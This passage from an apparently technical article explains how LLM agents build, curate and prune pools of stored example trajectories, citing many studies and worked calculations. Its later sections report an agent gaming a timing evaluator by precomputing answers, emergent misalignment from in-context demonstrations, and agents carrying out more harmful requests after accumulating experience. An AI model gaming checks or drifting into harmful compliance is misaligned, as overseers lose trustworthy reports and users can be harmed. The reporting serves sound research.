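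The agent did depend on the trajectories, since success on these tasks fell by up to 15 points when the researchers stopped the system from retrieving any. The pool must therefore have become useful fairly early in the stream. However, Zhou and colleagues had trained the second model to write this guidance, so it may get more out of a nearly empty pool than plain retrieval would.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a larger early gap, but its cold start affected the rules for using the memory, not the pool itself. The system learns from experience how valuable it is to retrieve again, bring in a plan or tidy up the memory. On a stream of 134 household tasks, it solved 33.3% of the first 30 when all these values started at zero and 46.7% when the researchers set sensible starting values, a difference of four tasks. On the remaining 104, it solved 73.1% and 74.0%, respectively.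 Even when the researchers reversed the starting values, it solved 71.2% of the later tasks.

A pool can also fail to start growing. If the model's accuracy p is only 5%, the first correct entry takes 20 queries on average. If the verifier is also imperfect, accepting 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the first entry is twice as likely to be wrong as right. A few human-written examples are most valuable here because they can raise p before the loop begins.

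The system can update the pool after a group of queries instead of after each one. Zhou and colleagues used the same version of the pool for every task in a group, and added the new trajectories when the group was finished. The tasks in a group can then run at the same time, but none of them can use another's trajectory as an example. A working assistant often has to delay updates too, because feedback comes late. If an analyst approves a query the next morning, the assistant can't use it as an example before then.

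### A batch in rounds

When all the queries are available at the start and nobody needs an immediate answer, the system can go over them several times. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method with four rounds. In the first round, the *warm-up*, the model attempts every query without examples. The system stores the correct answers and removes those queries from the batch. In the remaining rounds, it attempts only the unsolved queries, with up to three similar solved ones in the prompt:

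```
M = {}                               # the pool starts empty
for round = 1 to 4:
    for each query x not yet in M:
        if round = 1: E = {}         # warm-up, no examples
        else: E = those of the 3 queries most similar
                  to x that already have an answer in M
        sample answers to x with E in the prompt
        if one passes: M[x] = that answer
```

Suppose the shop's assistant works through a list of questions overnight. In the warm-up it solves the question about Norway but fails the one about Japan. In the second round, the prompt for Japan includes the Norwegian SQL, whichever question came first on the list. If the assistant solves the Japan question too, its SQL can help with a harder question that resembles Japan's but not Norway's. The easy queries leave the batch early, so the later rounds use their computation on the hard ones.

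The paper's text and its algorithm differ on which similar queries supply the examples. In the text, the three neighbours come from the queries that are still unsolved, each with its most recent answer. Those answers would mostly be wrong, since a query with a correct answer would no longer be unsolved. In the algorithm, the neighbours come from the whole batch, and the prompt includes only those with a stored correct answer. The pseudocode above follows the algorithm because it fits the paper's general description of examples taken from successful answers.

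The algorithm also chooses each query's three nearest neighbours in advance. If all three remain unsolved, the query gets no examples, even when its fourth-nearest neighbour has a good answer. An operator could avoid this by picking the three most similar queries among those already solved.

A first experiment compared two prompts on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. One prompt stayed the same for every attempt, while the other included similar questions as examples. Both had 65.2% coverage with one sample per question. With eight samples, coverage was 87.9% with similar questions and 85.9% with the fixed prompt, a difference of four questions. The prompt with similar questions reached 85.9% after six samples, a quarter fewer, although its greater length offset part of the saving.

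The main experiments compared the full method with two simpler versions on five benchmarks, with results averaged over four runs. One version removed solved queries but never showed examples, and the other showed random solved queries instead of similar ones. The table breaks down the gain in coverage, in percentage points, for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning mode off and on.

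| Benchmark | Reasoning off: random examples vs. none | Reasoning off: similar vs. random | Reasoning on: random examples vs. none | Reasoning on: similar vs. random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | +4.0 | +3.5 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| MinervaMath | +3.5 | +11.9 | +1.0 | +13.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +3.2 | +7.0 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Reasoning Gym | +6.5 | +1.5 | −2.8 | +3.4 |

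Much of the gain often came from having solved examples in the prompt, whether or not they were similar to the query. Similarity mattered most on MinervaMath, a set of quantitative problems. In a round-by-round comparison with reasoning on, MinervaMath coverage rose from 41.5% after the warm-up to 60.3% after one round with similar examples, but only to 48.9% with random ones. Random examples also show the model how to format an answer, so format alone probably doesn't explain the larger gain from similar ones. Some of the problems may be close enough to share a method or set-up.

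The other two models generally gained less. GPT-4.1 mini gained between 1.1 and 7.4 points over removal without examples, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing on Reasoning Gym.

These gains don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that similar worked examples can seriously harm reasoning models, because this method uses examples only on queries the model has already failed without them. A query solved in the warm-up also stays solved, so coverage can't fall. This limits the damage a misleading example can do, though it may still waste attempts.

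The method also used fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond with reasoning on, it used 4.8 million tokens in total, compared with 6.3 million for removal without examples, even though its prompts were longer. Failed attempts at hard questions tend to be long, so solving a question one round earlier avoids some of the longest outputs.

**Other ways of changing the prompt.** On MATH-500, the researchers also tried putting a fixed set of examples from earlier papers into every prompt. The growing pool gave better coverage for fewer tokens, even when the system chose from it at random, so similarity can't explain the result. The model's own solutions may suit it better, or the changing examples may lead it to try more varied approaches. To show that the same loop can work with other ways of varying the answers, the researchers also ran it without examples and instead raised the *temperature*, which controls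 how random the model's output is, starting at 0.3 and adding 0.4 each round.

The method needs queries that resemble each other. To test it on a mixed set, the researchers chose 60 questions that were far apart in embedding space, 20 each from LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Coverage after four rounds was 55.0% with either similar or random examples and 53.3% with none, a difference of one question.

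The main runs used the true answers as the verifier, so the system could stop trying a query as soon as it got the right answer, and it never stored a wrong final answer. An operator who already had the true answers wouldn't need the model, so these results apply most directly to tasks where software can check answers almost as reliably. The results also measure coverage, which doesn't show whether a system could pick out the correct answer by itself.

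The researchers ran three tests without a perfect verifier, and the method kept its advantage in all of them:

- On MinervaMath, a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers. This was a favourable choice of benchmark, because similar examples had helped most there.
- On GPQA-Diamond, the system removed a question once more than 75% of its answers agreed. They ran eight rounds and measured the accuracy of the final answer instead of coverage.
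- On MATH-500, they randomly flipped 5% of the verdicts, so some correct answers failed and some wrong ones passed.

The last test is milder than it sounds because the model used, GPT-4.1 mini, solves about 89% of MATH-500 in the warm-up. If 89% of the answers are correct and 5% of the verdicts are flipped, more than 99% of the accepted answers are still correct. On queries where the model is right 20% of the time, the same error rate would leave 83% of the accepted answers correct. Real judges can be far less accurate than this, and they tend to repeat the same mistake, which random flips don't reproduce.

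Removing accepted queries also makes it more harmful when a wrong answer passes, because the system stops working on that query and starts using the answer as an example for neighbouring queries. An operator with a weak verifier could use a few leftover attempts on accepted queries to check whether the model keeps giving the same answer.

### Showing hard examples first

*Adaptive Self-improvement LLM Agentic System for ML Library Development* describes a system for programming a new AI chip. The system also works in rounds, but it chooses its examples by difficulty. Its pool of examples starts empty, although the prompt already contains a reference guide and some usage patterns from the programming language's designers. The model attempts all 26 tasks several times in parallel, and the software runs the programs to check them.

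For each solved task, the system stores one program. It groups the correct programs by structure, picks one at random from each group and keeps the shortest of these. It also records the share of attempts that succeeded, with a low share marking the task as hard.

In the next round, the system shows the model only the programs from the hardest third of the solved tasks. If that solves nothing new, the system adds the middle third, and then the easiest third. Once it solves another task, it sorts the pool again and returns to the hardest examples. It stops when it has solved every task, or when showing the whole pool solves nothing new.

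In a test with GPT-4o, using three levels of difficulty gave 1.5 times the performance of mixing all the examples, for about the same number of input tokens. Hard examples probably contain more of what the unsolved tasks need, whereas a program the model writes correctly every time teaches it little. But with DeepSeek-V3, adding easier examples led to solutions that became better hard examples in later rounds, though it didn't immediately improve the overall result.

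Choosing the hardest solved examples makes sense for 26 tasks in one unfamiliar language, where almost any solved task is relevant. In a varied batch, a hard example on a different subject may not help. The shop could instead find the ten most similar solved questions and show the model the hardest three.

### Practice first, then a frozen pool

The operator can also build the whole pool before real use. An agent works through practice tasks and stores its successes, and the operator then freezes the pool. Every real query gets examples from the finished pool, so the cold start happens during practice, when no user is waiting. But the frozen pool gains no examples from real use, and it goes out of date when the environment changes.

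Sarukkai and colleagues studied this schedule in most detail. They call the basic version *Traj-Bootstrap*. Their agent, which uses GPT-4o-mini, retrieves examples repeatedly during a task:

1. It finds stored trajectories with similar goals and uses them to write a plan.
2. It reads the first observation and retrieves again, now comparing the goal, the plan and the observation.
3. It uses these examples to write its reasoning about what it has observed.
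4. It retrieves once more, comparing the goal, the plan and the new reasoning, and chooses an action.
5. It carries out the action and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the task ends or it runs out of steps.

When a search compares several things at once, the system averages their cosine similarities. The agent sees the relevant segment of each trajectory, so the examples can change from step to step. The prompts contain no other task-specific guidance and only the examples change, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of the pool.

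The three benchmarks were ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks. In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database and sees the results before it gives a final answer. In Wordcraft, it combines elements to make a target element. The pools started with 18 human-written examples for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft, where the researchers also tried starting with an empty pool. Each environment checked whether the agent had succeeded. InterCode-SQL did this by comparing the agent's result with a reference answer, which the shop's assistant wouldn't have for a new question.

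| | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Traj-Bootstrap | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With both curation methods | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Model fine-tuned on the curated trajectories | 96% | 79% | 74% |

Traj-Bootstrap cut the failure rate on ALFWorld from 27% to 11%, but the gain on InterCode-SQL was only four points. Even the simplest version, which stores every success and removes nothing, improved results on all three benchmarks.

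With one attempt per task, Traj-Bootstrap did about as well as the starting agent did with two or three attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This way of counting favours the retries because it assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt. Traj-Bootstrap requires that check only during practice, when it builds its pool of examples. Afterwards, the agent can benefit from the pool on tasks whose results nobody checks.

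Sarukkai and colleagues also list how much several approaches improve on the starting agent, apparently on ALFWorld. Giving the agent four attempts adds 21 points, the curated pool adds 20, engineering for the specific task adds 18, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o adds 15. They estimate that using the pool instead of the larger model would save more than $500,000 over a million tasks. Model prices change quickly, so the ranking is more informative than the estimated savings. The approaches can also be combined, since a larger model can use a pool too.

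### When to stop practising

Most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the practice tasks, of which the agent had up to 3,500. The remaining three quarters added many trajectories but improved success only a little, probably because the new trajectories were increasingly similar to those already in the pool. For example, the fortieth trajectory about heating food in a microwave mostly repeats the first, which may already help with dozens of tasks.

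An operator can check whether more practice still helps by testing a copy of the pool after 50, 100, 200 and 400 practice tasks. If the last doubling raises the score by less than a point, another is unlikely to be worthwhile. If the remaining failures are all of one kind, such as questions that join four tables, practice on that kind makes more sense than general practice.

The quality of the pool also varies between runs. Sarukkai and colleagues found this even when they repeated the same procedure on the same benchmark. They attribute it partly to the early trajectories, each of which can influence many later ones. For example, one run may first solve a household task by searching the cupboards in order, while another goes straight to the most likely place, and each approach can then spread through that run's pool. A single run may therefore be unusually good or bad, so comparing two methods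 on one run each may be misleading.

### Copying the best of five pools

The researchers use this spread to improve the pool. They build five pools in parallel, each from its own attempts at the same practice tasks, and track how well the agent has recently done with each. After 10 tasks, and again each time the number of tasks doubles, they replace the worst pool with a copy of the best. The copy and the original then diverge because the agent makes new attempts with each. The idea comes from *population-based training*, which does the same with models during training.

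Copying whole pools preserves combinations of examples that work well together. One trajectory might show how to find an object and another how to heat it, and scoring them separately could miss the value of having both.

The early choices depend heavily on luck. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, its measured rate over ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the pool with the highest measured rate may not be the best. This probably does little harm, since the pools are still small at that stage. The schedule makes only nine replacements over 3,500 tasks, and the later ones can draw on much more evidence.

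### Scoring individual examples

Replacing a whole pool also throws away its good trajectories. The second curation method therefore scores each trajectory by how the agent did when it used that trajectory as an example. For a trajectory τ, the score is

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ,

where the sums run over the tasks for which the system retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times the system retrieved τ during that task. Q is therefore a success rate in which tasks count for more if they used the example more often.

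Suppose the system retrieved a trajectory during three tasks:

| Task | Outcome | Retrievals | Outcome × retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 |

Q is 7/10 = 0.7, slightly above the plain success rate of two out of three. If the failure had been in task A instead of task B, Q would have been (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. The system gives a neutral score to any trajectory it has retrieved for fewer than three tasks, because one or two outcomes provide little evidence.

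After practice, the researchers collect the successful trajectories from all the pools and keep only the one with the highest Q for each practice task. This can favour a clean solution over one that succeeded despite bad decisions, which an ordinary check of the outcome can't do.

Q doesn't prove that an example caused the successes. An example can score badly just because the system retrieves it mainly for hard tasks. Failed attempts also tend to run until the step limit, so they may include more retrievals and pull the score down further. Choosing among trajectories for the same practice task reduces this problem, since the system will tend to retrieve them for similar new tasks. Deleting every trajectory in the pool with a Q below a fixed value would be riskier.

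With both methods, success was three to five points higher than with Traj-Bootstrap. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than better selection, since five pools mean five attempts at each practice task, and the combined pool can include tasks that a single run would have failed. Building five pools also takes about five times as much practice. A small team could reasonably start with one pool and try the curated version only if a few more points are worth the extra practice.

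The curated trajectories were also useful as training data. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on them beat showing them in the prompt by three points on ALFWorld and five on Wordcraft, but did three points worse on InterCode-SQL, so neither use is clearly better. An operator can start by using the trajectories as in-context examples and still fine-tune on them later, once they have proved useful.

### Finding practice tasks

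A collection phase needs tasks that resemble the real ones and come with a reliable check. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li and colleagues built a frozen pool of 623 trajectories, storing each one only after the environment's checker accepted the final state. They first ran an agent without memory several times on the candidate tasks and kept the groups of tasks that produced both successes and failures. This left out tasks the agent always solved, where memory could add little, and tasks it never solved.

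That is a sensible way to use a limited amount of practice. It also means that their gains, reported earlier, come from tasks where memory could improve the results. The improvement should be smaller for an assistant that already answers most of its questions correctly.

An agent that has no suitable tasks yet can practise on ones it invents, as in *PREPING* (2026). The system controls what the agent practises and which trajectories may enter the memory, because invented tasks can easily repeat each other or ask for something the environment can't do. They may also differ from what users want. An assistant with access to the shop's tables could invent hundreds of questions about customers and orders without knowing that the analysts mostly ask about returns.

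The shop's old monthly reports are probably better practice material. The engineer could take 200 questions whose answers appear in them, write five or six examples by hand and let the assistant work through the rest overnight in rounds. Comparing its answers with the reports would catch most of the wrong ones, and the small test database suggested earlier could catch a missing DISTINCT.

The engineer could then freeze this pool for the analysts' first week. New answers that they approve would go into a separate list, and every Friday she could add the sound ones to the pool as a new version. The assistant would learn more slowly than if it stored each answer immediately, but a careless approval on Monday couldn't affect Tuesday's answers, and she could return to last week's version if the new one made things worse.

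## How wrong examples spread and how to remove them

Adding new answers only once a week delays the harm from a careless approval, but some wrong answers will still enter the pool. How much harm they do depends largely on whether the verifier catches the later answers that copy them.

### The feedback path

Suppose the Norwegian query without DISTINCT entered the shop's pool because every Norwegian customer who ordered in March ordered exactly once, so the count was correct. When someone asks about Japan, the system retrieves this query and the model also leaves out DISTINCT. If an analyst approves the result, the pool then holds two faulty queries. A later question about Sweden may retrieve both, and a model that sees the same method twice is probably more likely to use it.

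A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates where this can lead. Suppose each prompt contains one example, drawn at random from the pool. The assistant is right 80% of the time after a correct example, 40% after a wrong one and 70% with no example. If a share w of the pool is wrong, its accuracy is

A = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w.

If the system stores every answer, the fraction of new entries that are wrong is 1 − A = 0.2 + 0.4w, where A is accuracy and w is the fraction of entries already in the pool that are wrong. The pool's fraction of wrong entries stops changing when the two fractions are equal, at w = 0.2/0.6, or one third. Accuracy is then 67%, lower than with no examples.

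The second version adds a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. By the earlier purity formula, the wrong share of newly accepted answers is 0.1(1 − A) / (0.95A + 0.1(1 − A)). This share equals w when w is just under 3% and accuracy is 79%. The table shows both versions, with each batch of queries taking its examples from the batch before.

| Batch | Store everything: accuracy | Store everything: wrong entries | With the check: accuracy | With the check: wrong entries |
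|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no examples) | 70.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 32.0% | 78.3% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 32.8% | 78.9% | 2.7% |
| Eventually | 66.7% | 33.3% | 78.9% | 2.7% |

With the check, the loop improves itself, because better examples lead to fewer wrong answers that could slip through.

On hard queries, verifier errors can more easily make the examples harmful. Suppose accuracy is 40% after a correct example, 5% after a wrong one and 30% with none. With the same verifier, which accepts 10% of wrong answers, the wrong share of the pool settles at 17% and accuracy at 34%. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, the wrong share settles at 36% and accuracy at 28%, which is worse than using no examples. None of these figures apply to a mistake that the verifier never catches, such as the missing DISTINCT.

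The calculation also assumes that every entry is equally likely to be shown. In the first example, showing a wrong entry instead of a correct one adds 0.4 wrong answers per use, so a wrong entry shown for ten queries causes four extra wrong answers. Without a check, all four enter the pool and can cause more. With a check that passes 10% of wrong answers, 0.4 of them enter on average, so the error tends to die out.

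### When wrong examples form a majority

When each prompt contains several examples, the share of wrong examples in the pool can settle at different levels depending on where it starts. Suppose each prompt has three random examples, and the assistant is right 90% of the time when at least two are correct but 10% of the time when at least two are wrong. If the system stores every answer, a pool that starts less than half wrong settles at about 15% wrong, while one that starts more than half wrong settles at about 85%.

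Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found this kind of split with language models. Their agents answered factual questions from a store of records and added their answers to it, and no records were ever removed. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, nearly all ended with either very few false records or almost only false ones. Only 3.6% ended in between, compared with the 20.6% expected if the results had been spread evenly. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store.

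Models became more likely to copy a false record as more of the retrieved records were false. Prior knowledge gave some protection. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. These rates may not apply to a pool of examples in practical use, because the records were short facts drawn at random. Ranking them by embedding similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

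In one comparison, the same number of corrections worked better early in the run than later for all five models. Labelling records by source helped only if the labels were related to whether the records were true.

A filter based on agreement among samples made the problem worse because false records were already in the majority. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) reports that a similar filter cut false entries by 31.8% and 26.6% on two sets of real conversations. There, the agent was extracting facts from a source text, so the samples could agree on a true statement. Agreement seems safe as a filter only while most of what the model sees is correct.

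The model is also unlikely to notice the problem on its own. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory. Distorted values raised the agent's failure rate by 43 points, and it cited the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. 80% of the distortions remained at the end of the dialogue. The model found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases when asked to diagnose these failures without knowing the outcome. When it knew it had failed, it mostly blamed its answer, since the stored record appeared to support it.

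### How closely agents follow their past answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, made the most direct study of this feedback. They ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It retrieved four past solutions for each of about 2,400 questions.
- AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds. It retrieved one example for each of 2,000 situations, and a prediction succeeded if it was close enough to the real path.
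- The CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of attack, if any, from network traffic. It retrieved three examples for each of 1,200 cases.

Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and followed one of four rules for storing new ones: add nothing, add everything, add what a language model judged successful, or add what matched the true answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. For EHRAgent, the model's judgement was just the agent's own signal that it had finished the task.

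| Storage rule | EHRAgent: accuracy | EHRAgent: entries | AgentDriver: success | AgentDriver: entries | CIC-IoT: accuracy | CIC-IoT: entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 16.89% | 100 | 40.53% | 180 | 60.25% | 100 |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 2,411 | 32.48% | 2,125 | 60.00% | 1,300 |
| Judged by a model | 31.35% | 1,881 | 37.03% | 1,161 | 60.67% | 1,083 |
| Judged against the truth | 38.86% | 1,012 | 50.94% | 1,178 | 63.33% | 860 |

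Checking answers against the truth always gave the best results, and storing every answer gave the worst. Letting the model judge which answers to store nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver did worse with this rule than with its fixed pool of examples. For the CIC-IoT agent, the results of all four rules were within about three points of each other.

EHRAgent's result with the model's judgement is surprising, because most of the answers it added must have been wrong. It added almost 1,800 but answered only about 750 questions correctly. Wrong code may still show which tables to use, and the larger pool contains closer matches to new questions. So wrong entries aren't always harmful, which fits the earlier finding that flawed worked solutions can help.

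Xiong and colleagues call the underlying behaviour *experience-following*. When a new query closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually closely resembled the stored output. For EHRAgent, they used text embeddings to measure the similarity of questions and a plagiarism detector to measure the similarity of programs. The pattern also held with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar questions often have similar correct answers, and the researchers plotted running averages of the two similarities, which can both rise as the pool grows.

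A second experiment, on AgentDriver, gives better evidence. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the true one. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the examples had been lowering it. When the agent stored everything, or relied on the model's judgement of what to store, the gap between using stored paths and using true ones kept widening. The researchers call this *error propagation*.

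With strict filtering, the agent at first did worse with its own paths as examples than with the true ones, but it gradually caught up and did slightly better after roughly 2,000 tasks. The accepted paths still contained small errors, so the pool didn't need perfect entries. The model's own earlier outputs may also have been easier for it to build on, but StreamBench couldn't separate this explanation from the effect of retrieval.

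### Rules for deleting entries

With the true paths swapped in, AgentDriver did about as well using only the entries the model had approved as it did using the much larger pool of all entries, so many entries were probably unnecessary. Xiong and colleagues tested two ways to remove them. Let R(t) be the number of times the system has retrieved an entry by time t.

*Periodic deletion* removes entries that the system has rarely used since an earlier time t′:

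R(t) − R(t′) ≤ α.

EHRAgent deleted any entry it hadn't retrieved in 200 tasks. The other two agents deleted entries they had retrieved no more than once in 300 tasks.

*History-based deletion* removes entries that tend to precede poor results:

R(t) ≥ n and (1/R(t)) Σ Φᵢ ≤ β,

where Φᵢ is the evaluator's score for the i-th task that used the entry. The researchers set n to 5, so that one or two failures couldn't condemn an entry. With β = 0.7, an entry used for six queries, of which three succeeded, has an average of 0.5 and is deleted. This is much like the Q score described earlier, but it acts on the pool while the agent is still running.

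The researchers also combined the two deletion rules. Their formula multiplies the two conditions, so it should delete only entries that meet both. But the combined rule left fewer entries than either rule alone, so the software evidently deleted entries that met either condition. The table gives accuracy or success, with the number of remaining entries in brackets. The same evaluator controlled additions and deletions.

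| Evaluator | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Model | Periodic | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Model | History-based | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Model | Combined | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Truth | None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
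| Truth | Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Truth | History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Truth | Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Periodic deletion removed most of the pool and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. It needs no evaluator, so it is safer when the evaluator is unreliable. History-based deletion improved performance for all three agents when it was based on the true answers. When it relied on the model's judgement instead, accuracy on CIC-IoT fell by 7.6 points, to well below that of the fixed pool, because the evaluator had accepted bad entries and then removed some good ones.

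History-based deletion also removes entries that are correct but make poor examples. The researchers use the term *misaligned experience replay* for cases where a stored query resembles the new one but the agent's output is quite different from the stored output. On EHRAgent's tasks, the deleted and retained entries had resembled the new questions about equally, but the agent's programs were much less similar to those in the deleted entries.

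As with the Q score, a low average may only reflect harder tasks, so an operator can archive these entries instead of deleting them.

The researchers then sorted the queries by kind, so that one kind followed another. For EHRAgent, history-based deletion alone did worse than the combined rule, probably because past success is weak evidence of success on a new kind of query. With a limit of 100 entries, EHRAgent still did much better than with the fixed pool of the same size.

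### Entries that were correct and no longer are

An entry can also become wrong when the conditions it depends on change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies this in games that come without instructions, where a rule that works on one level may fail on the next. The agent kept what it learned in scripts and notes, and the researchers followed these files through 689 level changes in seven runs.

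In one game, the horizontal controls reversed between levels 4 and 5, and again at level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5, where it was wrong. Two of them then changed the script to require the direction as an input each time. At level 6, they tried both directions and found the correct one within a few actions. The third run changed the stored direction instead, and repeated the mistake at level 6.

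Repeating the original check would not have exposed the stale value, because the value was still correct for level 4. An old entry has to pass the check under current conditions. If the shop changes its country column, the engineer needs to run the Norwegian query on the current table or, better, replace 'NO' with a value that the assistant looks up each time.

The agent's notes were harder to repair than its scripts. It added corrections without removing the old claims, and some corrections were wrong. In one game, the agent first described the player as two cells wide, then called this a mistake, and later restored the claim, leaving every version in the file. It abandoned scripts more readily, neither reusing nor rewriting 74% of those it had written before a level change. It could do this because it still had a complete log of the game, from which it could work out anything it had thrown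 away.

An entry can have a known source and still no longer apply. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic after someone cancels the booking. The system therefore stores when each statement is valid and links the statement to any later event that changes it. The shop could similarly record the version of the table layout with each entry and suspend the affected entries when the layout changes.

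Stale entries can override a correction in the prompt. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), someone asked an email assistant to confirm an address and supplied a corrected postcode. The assistant retrieved earlier correspondence and replied with the old postcode.

### Early solutions that block better ones

A stored solution can pass every check and still use a poor method. Once the system shows it for similar queries, the model may be less likely to try a better method, and each success adds another example of the same one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple software call and keeps using it.

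Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested how accumulated experience affects an agent's next step. Seven models worked on long programming and machine learning tasks. Around the middle of a run, the researchers copied the agent's current solution and erased its history, notes and code comments. They compared the next version produced with and without that experience on 32 tasks.

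Experience raised the average scores of six of the seven models by 0.036 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 0.013 lower on average, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. Agents with their memory intact avoided dead ends and reused settings that had taken a long search to find.

The losses had two main causes. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and dropped it. The copy with memory stayed with the weaker algorithm, while the copy without memory tried the stronger one again, implemented it correctly and overtook the copy with memory. On another task, GLM-5.2 with memory kept refining its existing approach, while the copy without memory tried a more aggressive variant and got a clearly better result.

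Carrying lessons from one task to another caused similar problems. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned that storing past results saves time, and it spent six rounds applying this to inputs that rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned a shortcut that exploited the evaluator. On a task to speed up the computation of a standard digital fingerprint, it calculated the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the saved copy once timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62, though the computation was no faster. A verifier that relied on the score would have stored this as an excellent example.

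One remedy is to make the agent reconsider its approach at intervals. The researchers evolved a set of instructions and software rules that, after every five new versions, prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Similarly, a system with a pool of examples can answer a small share of queries without them. If a fresh solution passes the same check and is shorter or faster, it can replace the old entry.

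### Misaligned behaviour learned from examples

In *emergent misalignment*, examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first found this in fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies it with examples in the prompt, which don't change the model's weights.

In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then answered 64 questions mostly about other things. It gave clearly misaligned answers about 30% of the time when the advice appeared as demonstrations, but less than 1% of the time when the same text appeared as documents to consult. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off the person's existing social support after seeing the demonstrations, but suggested gradually learning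 the language and building a community after seeing the documents.

The model gave misaligned answers only when it had both harmful documents and an instruction to follow their style. With harmful documents, adding the instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%. With safe documents, the same instruction produced none. The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

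A pool normally presents its entries as demonstrations, which is the format that caused the problem. Liu and colleagues reduced the misaligned answers to zero with a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence. This remedy has an obvious drawback for a pool, because the model is supposed to imitate the examples. Screening entries for harmful content before storing them is probably better, particularly if users' approval is the only check, because a user may well approve reckless advice.

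### Harmful drift without harmful examples

Agents can become less safe even when every stored task is harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build up experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful web requests the agents carried out. In the last column, extra instructions of the same length replaced the experience.

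| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer prompt, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Prompt length can't explain the rise in harmful actions. The stored experience showed how to complete tasks and contained no refusals, and retrieving more of it increased them further. In some cases, the experience had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed, so part of the rise reflects greater competence. Adding refusals to the pool reduced harmful actions but also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

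*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found a larger drop in refusals by a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it collected strategies from repairing software, and 54.4% afterward. Telling it to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60 and then deteriorated suddenly. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The rating was a false pass because it measured the customer's satisfaction and ignored the company's interests. Each test used only ten queries, but the case shows that a single highly rated mistake can change an agent's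 behaviour within a few rounds.

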